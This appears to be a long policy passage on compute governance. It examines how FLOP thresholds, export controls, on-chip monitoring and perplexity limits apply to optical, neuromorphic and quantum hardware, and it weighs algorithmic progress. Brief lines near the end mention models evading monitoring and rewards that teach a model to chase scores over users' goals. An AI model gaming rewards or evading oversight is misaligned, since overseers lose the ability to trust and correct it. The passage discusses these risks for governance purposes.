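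The study's treatment of BitNet, another unusual design, mixes energy efficiency into the count of operations. BitNet models use weights with so few possible values that additions can replace multiplications. Erben and colleagues compare the energy per operation, 7.66 pJ for an ordinary 16-bit model and 0.20 pJ for BitNet, and reduce the formula from 6ND to 0.16ND in proportion. The example run would then count as 1.6 × 10²⁴ FLOP, below the EU threshold. But removing every multiplication and keeping every addition would only halve the number of operations, to 3ND. If regulators applied the energy method to optical or neuromorphic chips, a model would be exempt from the rules because it was trained on more efficient hardware, even if it was just as capable.

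Quantum computers have no obvious equivalent of a FLOP. A gate on one of 70 qubits is a single physical operation, but a full classical simulation would have to update 2⁷⁰ amplitudes. Each update takes up to 14 FLOP, so simulating the gate could take about 1.7 × 10²² FLOP.

| Computation | Digital equivalent | Operations on the device |
|---|---|---|
| One pass through a 1,000×1,000 optical core | 2 million FLOP | About 2,000 numbers loaded or stored |
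| One quiet spiking neuron | 8,192 FLOP | 164 additions |
| One busy spiking neuron | 8,192 FLOP | 26,214 additions |
| One gate on a 70-qubit computer | 1.7 × 10²² FLOP | 1 gate |

If a quantum computation were measured by the digital operations needed to simulate it, a circuit of about 600 such gates would exceed the EU threshold of 10²⁵ operations. IBM's 70-qubit calculation in July used more gates than that to solve a sampling problem unrelated to training AI. The count for a given circuit could also fall whenever someone found a faster way to simulate it. If each gate counted as one operation instead, no practical quantum computation would come near the threshold. A useful threshold for quantum training would need a different unit, but there is little reason to choose one before a quantum training method works at scale.

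### Export controls on AI chips

Training thresholds apply to a total, built up over weeks or months. US export controls apply to the speed of a chip and restrict its sale to certain countries. The Bureau of Industry and Security, the US agency responsible, introduced the main controls on AI chips in October 2022 and revised them a year later. The revised rule scores a chip by this formula:

score = trillions of operations per second × bits per operation

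The main limit in the October 2023 rule was a score of 4,800, with lower limits for chips that pack a lot of performance into a small area. The score multiplies a chip's operations per second by the number of bits in each operation, so a chip doesn't score higher simply because it does more operations at lower precision. Rubin, for instance, scores 140,000 at both 4 and 8 bits.

The original rule treated analog chips separately, multiplying their speed by 8 whatever their precision. The 2023 revision replaced this with a single formula, and its notes list neural and in-memory processors among the chips covered. The formula uses the bit length of the larger input to each multiplication. For most optical processors, this could be the precision of the digital-to-analog converters, even if noise makes the result less accurate.

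The table applies the formula to systems described earlier. The image classifier ACCEL receives its input directly as light, so its bit length is an assumption.

| Chip | Trillion operations per second | Bits | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| NVIDIA's Rubin GPU | 35,000 | 4 | 140,000 |
| Lightmatter's processor | 65.5 | 16 | 1,048 |
| Neurophos's planned Tulkas T100 | 470,000 | 4 | 1,880,000 |
| ACCEL, highest count | 4,560 | 8 (assumed) | 36,000 |
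| ACCEL, stricter count | 300 | 8 (assumed) | 2,400 |

The formula gives sensible results for Lightmatter's processor and the Tulkas T100, which multiply matrices much as a GPU does. ACCEL scores more than seven times the limit if one counts the operations done by light in its fixed plates, but half the limit if one counts those a small digital network would need for the same accuracy. A chip that recognises a few kinds of image is no use for training language models, but the formula doesn't account for whether a chip's weights can change.

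Spiking chips are less of a problem here than under a training threshold, because the formula uses a chip's peak speed, which doesn't depend on how often its neurons fire. Regulators would still have to decide whether adding a weight when a spike arrives counts as a multiply-accumulate operation, but they could settle that once for each type of chip.

Some export rules already name new kinds of computer. The Wassenaar Arrangement, an agreement among about 40 countries on exports with military uses, has long listed "neural computers" and "optical computers" regardless of their performance. Its definition of an optical computer requires logic elements made of directly coupled optical devices. Most of today's optical processors convert signals back to electronic form between neural-network layers, so the definition might not cover them. Naming a technology in advance therefore does not guarantee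 that a rule will cover the machines people later build.

*Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026) describes a more general weakness of export controls. They can restrict a sale, but they don't let regulators check where a chip goes afterwards or whether a restricted buyer is renting similar chips through the cloud. The same would be true for optical or neuromorphic chips.

### Separate controls on quantum computers

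In September 2024, the US introduced export controls that measure a quantum computer by its number of physical qubits and the error rate of its two-qubit operations. Several allies adopted similar limits. The more qubits a machine has, the more errors it can make and still fall under the controls. These are some of the levels:

| Physical qubits | Controlled if the error rate is no higher than |
|---|---|
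| 34 to 99 | 0.01% |
| 100 to 199 | 0.1% |
| 200 to 349 | 0.2% |
| 1,100 to 1,999 | 0.6% |
| 2,000 or more | Any error rate |

Combining qubit count and error rate makes sense because neither is very informative alone. A machine with thousands of qubits is of little use if errors ruin every calculation, and a few perfect qubits are easy to simulate on a conventional computer. For example, a full description of 34 qubits takes about 137 gigabytes at 8 bytes per amplitude, which fits in the memory of one Rubin GPU.

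The rule has abrupt thresholds. At an error rate of 0.1%, it covers a 100-qubit machine but not a 99-qubit one. It also does not account for speed, although superconducting machines can be about a thousand times as fast as trapped-ion machines. The rule counts physical qubits, so a better error-correcting code could greatly increase the number of logical qubits in a machine without changing its legal status.

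Quantum controls have little to do with AI training. In *The Nexus of Quantum Technology, Intellectual Property, and National Security*, Kop (2026) writes that the most important advantages of quantum technology may come from code-breaking and quantum sensors. Kop also describes a different supply chain, with chokepoints in cooling equipment, isotopes, lasers and light detectors. For compute governance, the quantum rule is most useful as an example of how governments can regulate an immature technology using units specific to it.

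### Monitoring built into chips

Training thresholds rely mainly on figures that developers report themselves. Ansari reviews 20 ways hardware could help monitor, verify or enforce rules, and rates how ready each one is. Cloud providers' billing records are already usable. On-chip meters that count operations still need research and development, as do most of the tools an international treaty would rely on. By one estimate, chip companies would need 18 months to four years to develop such features, and it would take another four years for enough of the new chips to be in use.

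Some designs depend more than others on how a GPU works. NVIDIA's H100 already has counters for floating-point operations, instructions and memory accesses, which engineers could adapt for regulation. Those counters would not record multiplications done by light. An optical processor's control chip could count how many times it sent data through the core and multiply by the number of multiply-accumulate operations per pass, but the processor's maker would have to build in that feature.

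A more ambitious design encloses the AI chip, its memory and a small "guarantee processor" in a tamper-proof case. Petrie, Aarne and colleagues (2025), in *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute*, describe how it would work:

1. The guarantee processor sits between the AI chip and the outside world, where it can read all the data and instructions going in and out.
2. It encrypts and signs records of what the chip has done.
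3. Processors in different cases combine their records to show, for example, that a training run stayed below a certain number of FLOP, without revealing the model or the exact total.
4. If someone tries to open the case, the device erases its secret keys and can also disable the AI chip permanently.

The processor could also enforce rules, such as blocking a large calculation that doesn't have a valid licence. Petrie and colleagues are confident that some version is feasible, but expect early ones to be less secure.

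This design could work with optical and neuromorphic chips because it monitors data instead of the arithmetic. An optical core reads its inputs from digital memory and writes its results back, so the guarantee processor could record both and work out the number of MACs. A spiking chip would be harder to meter from outside because the number of operations depends on spikes between neurons inside the chip. With quantum computers, the guarantee processor could record the gate commands sent by the control electronics, but regulators would still have to decide how much computation those gates should count as.

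Other tools detect training by its side effects. Software trained on data from a computing cluster identified AI training with 95% accuracy across ten kinds of model, using measurements such as power, network traffic and memory use. Large training runs also draw a lot of power steadily. Such software would need new examples before it could recognise training on an optical system. A neuromorphic system might draw power irregularly, although a long training run would probably keep even these chips busy.

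Checking a chip's location depends much less on how it computes. A trusted server sends the chip a coded message and times the reply. Since no signal travels faster than light, a reply within a millisecond proves the chip is at most 150 kilometres away. Any device with a secure digital controller could do this, whether it calculates with light, spikes or qubits.

Ansari excludes all three technologies from the review's detailed assessment and says that the effects of optical and quantum hardware on governance have been explored less than those of neuromorphic hardware. The suggestions here about how these tools might work on other machines are therefore untested inferences from the designs.

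### Do neuromorphic systems escape the rules?

Kashif and colleagues argue that neuromorphic systems undermine three kinds of regulation. Compute thresholds fail because they count floating-point operations, while neuromorphic chips compute with spikes. Inspecting a model's weights fails because a chip that keeps learning keeps changing them. Rules on training data fail because such a chip may learn from whatever its sensors pick up, with no separate training stage and no fixed dataset to document.

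The argument about thresholds is weak for large models. Its main evidence is IBM's 73-fold efficiency figure for NorthPole, a chip that doesn't use spikes. That figure comes from running a model that was already trained, while the EU and California thresholds apply to training. Running a 3-billion-weight model also takes about 6 billion operations per token on NorthPole or a GPU, though NorthPole uses less energy for them.

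Rules based on training compute also apply to spiking language models, because developers train them on GPUs. SpikingBrain's 7-billion-weight model processed about 150 billion tokens in its additional training, or 6.3 × 10²¹ FLOP by the usual formula. Under the EU guidelines, the training of the conventional model it started from would also count. The total is still below the threshold, because of the model's small size rather than its use of spikes. Kashif and colleagues also cite a US reporting requirement for models trained with more than 10²⁶ FLOP, but it had ended in January 2025, when the government revoked the order behind it.

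The paper's point about weights is stronger, but mainly for small devices that learn while in use. The large models that have run on Loihi 2 and NorthPole have fixed weights, and inspectors could examine the files that engineers loaded them from. Analog chips raise a related problem that the paper doesn't develop. Their weights can drift, and two chips loaded with the same file can behave differently, so inspectors would have to test the device as well as examine the file.

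For chips that do keep learning, Kashif and colleagues propose a simple measure:

weight-change ratio = weights changed in a period / total weights

If 1,310 of a chip's 131,000 connections changed, the ratio of changed connections to total connections would be 1%. A sudden rise in this ratio could mean that the device was adapting to new conditions or that someone had tampered with it. Regulators could then restrict the device without seeing its weights. A small change to an important weight can matter more than many changes elsewhere, so the ratio would work better as a warning than as proof of safety.

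Another proposal is for makers of chips for small devices to publish the energy used per result instead of the number of operations. Loihi 2 uses about 0.0025 millijoules to recognise a handwritten digit, compared with 10 to 30 millijoules on a GPU with similar accuracy. Energy per result is useful to someone choosing a chip for a battery-powered sensor, but it is a poor guide to risk because two chips can use very different amounts of energy to run the same model with the same abilities.

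The argument about data is most convincing for products such as medical monitors. The EU's rules for high-risk systems require developers to document their training data and check its quality, which is difficult if a device keeps learning from each patient. Compute thresholds would not help here, even if regulators could count spikes perfectly, because models this small are far below them.

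## Would new hardware remove the need for compute governance?

New hardware would not remove the reasons for compute governance, but it could make large training runs cheaper, easier to hide and harder to keep within a few countries. The evidence mostly suggests that better hardware would require new rules, rather than remove the risks or make governance unworkable. So far, better training methods have challenged existing rules more than new hardware has.

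### Cheaper computation and the risks of AI

The hopeful argument is that cheap computing power would stop a few companies from dominating AI, because many others could afford to train large models. Pilz, Heim and Brown (2023), in *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities*, explain why this is only half true. They write a model's performance as

p = f_a(f_h(i))

Here i is the money spent, f_h turns dollars into operations, and f_a turns operations into performance, such as accuracy on test data. Better hardware raises f_h, which has two effects. A given performance takes less money, so more people can reach it (the access effect). A given budget also buys more performance, so the richest developers can reach higher performance than before (the performance effect).

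Suppose new hardware makes computation ten times cheaper and budgets stay the same. The table starts from a 2024 estimate by Sastry and colleagues that renting enough chips for 10²⁶ operations would cost at least $100 million, or about a dollar per 10¹⁸ operations.

| Developer | Budget | Operations before | Operations after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leading company | $1 billion | 10²⁷ | 10²⁸ |
| Smaller company | $100 million | 10²⁶ | 10²⁷ |
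| Research group | $1 million | 10²⁴ | 10²⁵ |

Suppose a model needs 10²⁷ operations of training before it can help amateurs carry out serious cyberattacks. At first, only the leading company can train such a model. Once hardware becomes cheaper, the smaller company can too. By then, the leading company can use 10²⁸ operations and may discover abilities that no model has had before. It still has ten times as much computing power as the smaller company and a thousand times as much as the research group.

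By the formula C = 6ND, the leading company could use its gain to train a model with 3.2 times as many weights on 3.2 times as much data. It might not find that much good text, but it could instead train an even larger model or do more reinforcement learning (RL), the later stage of training that rewards a model for successful answers.

Real budgets are unlikely to stay fixed. Pilz and colleagues report that AI companies' investment rose thirtyfold between 2013 and 2021, mostly at the largest developers, which widened their lead. Such a lead can shrink where performance has a ceiling. Programs that recognise handwritten digits passed 99% accuracy in the early 2000s, so extra computation now brings almost no benefit and small developers have caught up. General-purpose models show no sign of such a ceiling.

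The delay between a discovery and its spread gives a leading developer that finds a dangerous ability first time to warn others and build defences, for example by repairing software before weaker models can attack it. But Pilz and colleagues warn that defence may not keep up in some fields, such as biotechnology. Cheaper hardware shortens the delay for everyone.

More efficient inference adds to the risk in a different way, because the same budget can run ten times as many copies of a finished model. Analog hardware might reduce the risk of theft if a model's weights worked properly only on the device they were trained on. But such a model would also be harder for inspectors to copy and test, and its developer would have a strong commercial reason to make the weights transferable. There is little support for the idea that new hardware would make regulation unnecessary.

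### Who could make the machines?

A more serious claim is that new hardware would make governance unworkable. Regulators have leverage because training a leading model takes thousands of chips that only a few factories can make. They would lose most of that leverage if a small machine from an ordinary factory could do the same work. How close each technology comes to this depends on its other parts as well as its processor.

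| Technology | Who could make it | What would remain scarce |
|---|---|---|
| Optical processors | Factories with older equipment, at least for the optical chips | Good electronics and fast memory |
| Neuromorphic and in-memory chips | Many ordinary chip factories, though some designs need new materials | Memory on each chip, so a large model needs many chips |
| Quantum computers | A few specialised companies | Lasers, isotopes and cooling equipment |
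| Chips with a model built in | Ordinary factories for digital versions, nobody yet for glass ones | A trained model to copy |

Of the three technologies, optical processors are the most likely to weaken control over chip factories. Export controls deny China extreme ultraviolet lithography, the technique for printing the finest circuits, but *Controlling Light*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, reports that optical chips do not need it. The Chinese company SMIC made the image classifier ACCEL with a decades-old 180-nanometre process, and Lightmatter's optical chips use a 90-nanometre process.

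Factories like these are common, and many already make optical parts for telecommunications, so they would be hard to restrict without disrupting ordinary trade. By contrast, controls on AI chips for data centres affect few other buyers because these chips are a small share of production. Sastry and colleagues estimate that they made up less than 1% of advanced chips in 2022 and about one in 400,000 of all chips.

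Still, a new technology usually starts with very few makers. If Neurophos's tiny modulators succeed, for example, regulators could begin by asking one company for its customer list. Governance would become harder if other manufacturers learned to copy the design.

### Would a large installation still be visible?

Regulators can spot large training runs partly by the space and power they need, and more efficient hardware would reduce both for any given run. The example run of 6 × 10²⁵ FLOP would take about 5,700 Rubin GPUs 14 days at half their peak 8-bit speed, drawing about 14 megawatts. A machine ten times as efficient would draw 1.4 megawatts and produce a tenth of the heat, so its cooling equipment would be less conspicuous.

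Hiding such a machine would be fairly easy. CSIS's *Securing the AGI Laurel* suggests that China could already disguise much larger clusters by putting them in aluminium smelters or in industrial parks near hydroelectric dams, where heavy power use is normal. But a developer competing for the best model would probably use the saved power for a bigger run. If the run still filled a 100-megawatt data centre, the site would be as visible as before. Better efficiency therefore mainly helps hide runs by developers who are behind the leaders.

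Today's optical hardware would be easy to spot. If Lightmatter's processor could train models, the example run would need about 1.5 million of them, again assuming half their peak speed, and they would draw about 120 megawatts. Neuromorphic chips would also show up in purchase records. Training a model with 550 billion weights typically takes 8.8 terabytes of memory, not counting activations, and that would fill about 39,000 NorthPole chips.

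Memory purchases could reveal an optical system that used little power. If the system needed as much fast memory as the 5,700 GPUs it replaced, its owner would have to buy about 1.6 petabytes, and three companies make most of the world's supply. Computing inside the memory would avoid these purchases, but the owner would then need a very large number of unusual chips.

A finished model built into a material would be the hardest to detect. Wright and colleagues estimate that their proposed glass tube would use 100 microjoules per pass, so producing 10,000 tokens a second would take about one watt, too little for power monitoring to reveal. But somebody would first have to train the model on other hardware and then manufacture the tube, and regulators could act at either point. For existing technologies, detection will probably get harder but looks far from impossible.

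### Do export controls encourage rivals?

Sastry and colleagues acknowledge that denying a country chips gives it a reason to build its own supply chain, which would eventually reduce other governments' influence. Chinese interest in optics fits this argument. In 2023 Chen Wenling, an economist at a government-backed think tank, said that optical chips could allow China "to change lanes and overtake". Chen expected a production line to open that year, but CSIS found its status unclear.

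In June 2026, Shanghai Jiao Tong University and Lightelligence opened a laboratory for optical computing. Jiang describes it in *Facing US chip curbs, China launches photonics lab to power AI* as China's first to combine industry and academic research in this field. Its director, Zou Weiwen, calls optics an important route to more computing power but acknowledges "fundamental scientific challenges" and a lack of mature software, according to The Next Web's *China opens its first photonic computing lab as it bets on light* (2026).

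Making optical processors in older factories would not free China from every restriction. An optical processor needs electronics to convert and store its data. Lightmatter uses 12-nanometre chips for this, and US controls were meant to stop China from making logic chips finer than about 14 to 16 nanometres. Lightelligence's chief executive has argued that optics could let 28-nanometre electronics match 7-nanometre chips, but no one has shown this for training a large model. TechRadar's *Not exactly a DeepSeek moment for AI accelerators* describes ACCEL and LightGen as chips that use light for narrow tasks, not as replacements for GPUs in training.

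China also has an easier way around the controls. SMIC made 7-nanometre chips in 2022 by exposing each pattern several times with older lithography machines. *The Lithography Loophole* (Fedasiuk and Torres, 2026) predicts that China's several hundred such machines will print millions of high-end chips in 2026, which Huawei will package into AI processors. These are conventional digital chips that developers can use for training now. The same factories could supply the electronics for optical processors, but their success with conventional chips makes optical processors less urgent for China.

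CSIS expects China to invest in neuromorphic computing as well, because export controls on it are weaker or absent, but notes that China could put its money into the wrong technology. Meanwhile, China reportedly plans to spend $295 billion on a national network of ordinary data centres that would run largely on Chinese chips by 2028, according to The Next Web.

Export controls probably encourage research into alternatives to GPUs, but it is hard to say by how much. Optical computing also attracts investment in countries with free access to NVIDIA's GPUs, and China listed photonics as a priority in its five-year plan for 2021 to 2025, before the main US controls on AI chips began in 2022. The incentive is a real drawback of the controls, but so far it has not produced a machine that can replace the chips they restrict.

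### Sudden and gradual change

A tenfold gain would be much easier for governments to handle over several years than in one. If GPU performance per dollar keeps rising by 49% a year, it will take 5.8 years to increase tenfold, and governments could adjust their limits several times in that period. Sastry and colleagues recommend reviewing thresholds and lists of controlled technology at least once a year.

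Neurophos's planned T100 chip is an example of what a sudden change might look like. If the company's claims are right, a thousand T100s would do as much 4-bit arithmetic as 13,400 Rubin GPUs, on 1 to 2 megawatts instead of 34. A register that counted only chips would not reveal how much computing power the buyer had gained. The T100 is for inference, though, so it would not immediately let its owner train a leading model.

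Who gets the new hardware also matters. If it went on general sale, the smaller company in the earlier example could train a model that had been beyond its budget, and the leading company would lose most of the time it might have used to prepare defences. If the leading company kept the hardware to itself, it would have 100 times as much computing power as the smaller company, up from ten times. Pilz and colleagues already see a mild version of this at companies such as Google, which design their own chips and can use them earlier and more cheaply than outsiders.

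New hardware seems unlikely to take regulators completely by surprise because it takes time to manufacture. Engineers have to make test chips, find a factory and produce thousands of working units, and regulators can watch for each of these steps. A better training algorithm leaves far fewer traces. It may be only a few pages of code, and a developer can start using it on existing chips the same day.

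### Algorithmic progress

Algorithmic progress means getting the same performance from less computation, through better model designs, training methods or data. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho et al., 2025) estimates that it improves efficiency about sixfold a year. *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (Ball, 2025) gives a figure of 400% a year, or fivefold.

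Patel and Han (2026), in *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*, measured a much slower rate in small experiments. They combined public model designs and datasets from each year between 2019 and 2025, trained models with up to 10¹⁹ FLOP and compared their scores on ten fairly easy tests. Better data had made training 12 times as efficient, and better model designs had made it 3.7 times as efficient. If these gains multiply, training became about 44 times as efficient in six years, or about 1.9 times as efficient each year.

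| Type of progress | Gain per year | Time to a tenfold gain |
|---|---|---|
| GPU performance per watt, lower estimate | 1.29-fold | 9 years |
| GPU performance per dollar | 1.49-fold | 5.8 years |
| Algorithms and data, small public experiments | 1.9-fold | 3.6 years |
| Algorithms and data, Ho and colleagues | 6-fold | 1.3 years |

The experiments leave out companies' secret methods and any gains that appear only in large models, so they probably understate progress at the leading developers. Even the slower rate they measure is faster than the rate at which GPUs improve. The importance of data is also relevant to rival hardware, because a better dataset should help optical and neuromorphic computers as well as GPUs, whereas a model design tuned for GPUs might help only GPUs.

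Cheaper hardware brings more developers above a fixed compute threshold. At the price used earlier, reaching the EU's threshold of 10²⁵ FLOP costs about $10 million, and making operations ten times cheaper would cut that to $1 million. Better algorithms instead let more capable models stay below the threshold. If algorithmic efficiency improves sixfold a year, a developer could match a model that now takes 10²⁶ FLOP with less than 10²⁵ after about 15 months. New hardware would not let more capable models stay below the threshold as long as regulators counted its work in equivalent digital operations.

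Even with conventional chips, training compute is already an imperfect guide to a model's capability. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, Kaplan (2026) writes that algorithmic progress has dominated recent gains in capability. Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, also disclosed that the company trained most of the Claude models it released in 2026 with less than 10²⁶ FLOP, which is below California's threshold. Some of these models still advanced the frontier. According to IT之家's *Anthropic 回应 OpenAI“AI 限速”倡议*, many of them used far less than 10²⁶ FLOP.

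In 100 days, one Rubin GPU at half its peak 8-bit speed does about 7.6 × 10²² operations. It would need to be 1,300 times as fast to complete a training run of 10²⁶ operations in that time. If algorithms improved sixfold a year, they would close this gap in four years with no new hardware, or in 2.7 years with a chip ten times as fast. This calculation is only illustrative, because large models need more memory than one GPU has, and nobody knows whether such rapid progress will continue or apply fully to small runs.

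Lennart Heim, one of the researchers who developed the idea of compute governance, has long expected it to be temporary. *Lennart Heim on the compute governance era* (Wiblin and Harris, 2023) suggests a limit of a decade or two, after which a home computer might be able to train a dangerous model. Heim hopes regulation will allow time to build defences. Sastry and colleagues also expect progress in hardware and software to put risky abilities within reach of "ungovernable" computers. A successful rival to the GPU would make this happen sooner, but keeping GPUs would not prevent it.

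### Updating thresholds and registering hardware

The simplest response is to change the thresholds in the law, but regulators would have to choose what a threshold should track, because a single number can't track both dangerous abilities and the leading developers. To keep covering models with a particular dangerous ability, regulators would have to lower the threshold as algorithms improved, which would bring in more and more small developers. If they wanted to cover only the leading developers, they might have to raise it as budgets grew, and models with older but still dangerous abilities would then fall outside the rules.

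Governments could also require the owners of large installations to register them. Heim suggested in 2023 that this might start with anyone who had more than 5,000 chips, and that cloud providers could report who was using many chips and for how long. Probably fewer than 30 organisations were then renting or buying enough chips to train a leading model. Registration and reporting are more practical than inspecting every program, and wouldn't require providers to read their customers' data.

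A register should record new hardware by its total performance and memory instead of the number of chips. By their makers' figures, 5,000 T100s would do about 7,000 times as many operations a second as 5,000 of Lightmatter's processors, though at lower precision. Makers could report new designs before selling them in large numbers, which would give regulators time to decide how to count the operations these designs perform. Small devices, such as neuromorphic heart monitors, could be exempt.

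### Rules for developers

Ball would regulate companies instead of individual models. A model is a poor basis for a law because developers change its weights often, sometimes almost weekly, and future models might learn continuously. Rules for a company could cover its security and research practices and every model it trains, including those it uses only internally. The rules would apply whether the company used GPUs, optical chips or neuromorphic chips.

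In Ball's version, developers could choose to follow standards set by private bodies authorised by the government. In return, they would have some protection from lawsuits over what their customers did with the models. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, prefers legal requirements. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (November 2026), he called for mandatory risk assessments, outside testing and government power to block risky training. thezvi notes in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* that Amodei describes these proposals as a minimum.

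Rules for companies adapt well to new hardware but may miss new companies. If a cheap machine let an unknown startup train a leading model, regulators would need a way to notice. Computing power could still serve as a first filter, alongside spending and test results. Once the rules covered a company, its duties would no longer depend on the exact number of operations it had used.

### Limits on measured capability

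Another approach is to limit what a model can do, however its developer trained it. OpenAI's *Perplexity and Intelligence*, written by its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, in November 2026, proposes a limit based mainly on perplexity. A model with a perplexity of 2 is, on average, as uncertain about the next token as about the toss of a fair coin. Researchers usually report the logarithm of perplexity, which is the loss in pretraining, the first stage of training.

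On OpenAI's own code, log-perplexity fell from about 0.99 for GPT-3.5 to 0.91 for GPT-4. A later model, at about 0.76, began to produce groundbreaking results in mathematics. If these are natural logarithms, the typical probability given to the correct next token rose from 37% for GPT-3.5 to 47% for the later model. Pachocki expects further major abilities to appear at around 0.68 to 0.70. Developers would agree not to cross a chosen log-perplexity until they had reached a specific milestone in understanding and monitoring AI behaviour.

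Such a limit would automatically include the effects of better hardware, algorithms and data. For this reason, a researcher at METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, considers perplexity a much better guide than computing power alone (quoted by thezvi in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*). The pace of improvement can also change quickly. Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026), in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, calculate that OpenAI's log-perplexity fell by about 0.022 a year until early 2026 and by 0.156 a year afterwards, seven times as fast. OpenAI attributes the acceleration mostly to long-term research and investment in computing power.

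Kaplan welcomes the publication of these figures but doubts that loss alone can serve as a limit, because reinforcement learning can make a model far more capable without changing its pretraining loss. IT之家 reports that Kaplan compared several OpenAI models using Anthropic's version of an index that combines many tests.

| Model | Pretraining loss | Capability score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.904 | 127 |
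| o1 | 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |

A limit of 0.89 would have stopped GPT-4.5 but allowed the more capable o3. Kaplan also warns that developers could manipulate the measure, and that limiting only pretraining would push them towards more reinforcement learning. Badly designed rewards can teach a model to pursue high scores instead of its users' goals. *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) summarises the further worry that developers could use a pause to find better training methods.

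Pachocki had acknowledged several of these problems, including the difficulty of comparing developers that use different data. OpenAI's leaders, Sam Altman and Greg Brockman, now propose using perplexity alongside other evaluations. They add in OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future* that shared standards should allow for different technical approaches, which would presumably include different hardware.

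Analog hardware would also complicate testing, because noise affects a model's predictions and the same weights could have a higher loss on one device than on another. A developer might pass the test on a noisy device and then run the model on a better one. Testers would have to examine the most accurate version available, including a digital copy if one existed.

Kaplan's alternatives rely less on a single number. They include tests of the finished model, direct tests of whether it can evade monitoring, measurements of how much AI is speeding up research, auditors inside companies, and a delay before a new model helps build its successor. None of these depends on the type of chip. But abandoning compute thresholds altogether would be a mistake, because they can alert regulators before training begins, while most of the alternatives can start only once a model exists.

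### Treaties and hardware research

International proposals differ in whether they would restrict hardware research. In 2025 the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which wants to halt the development of superintelligence, published a draft agreement that would restrict research into training algorithms and more efficient AI chips. OpenAI's proposed limits apply to models, so they would not restrict hardware research. Heim has suggested an international "compute bank", a group of data centres run by a new agency that would control access to them. This would restrict the use of powerful machines but not research into new ones.

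A ban on hardware research would be hard to define. The modulators and lasers in an optical processor also have uses in telecommunications, and scientists want quantum computers mainly for purposes other than AI. A treaty could more easily require countries to report large installations of any new processor and agree in advance on how to measure them. It would cover optical or neuromorphic machines if they became useful for training, and negotiators would not have to predict which will succeed.
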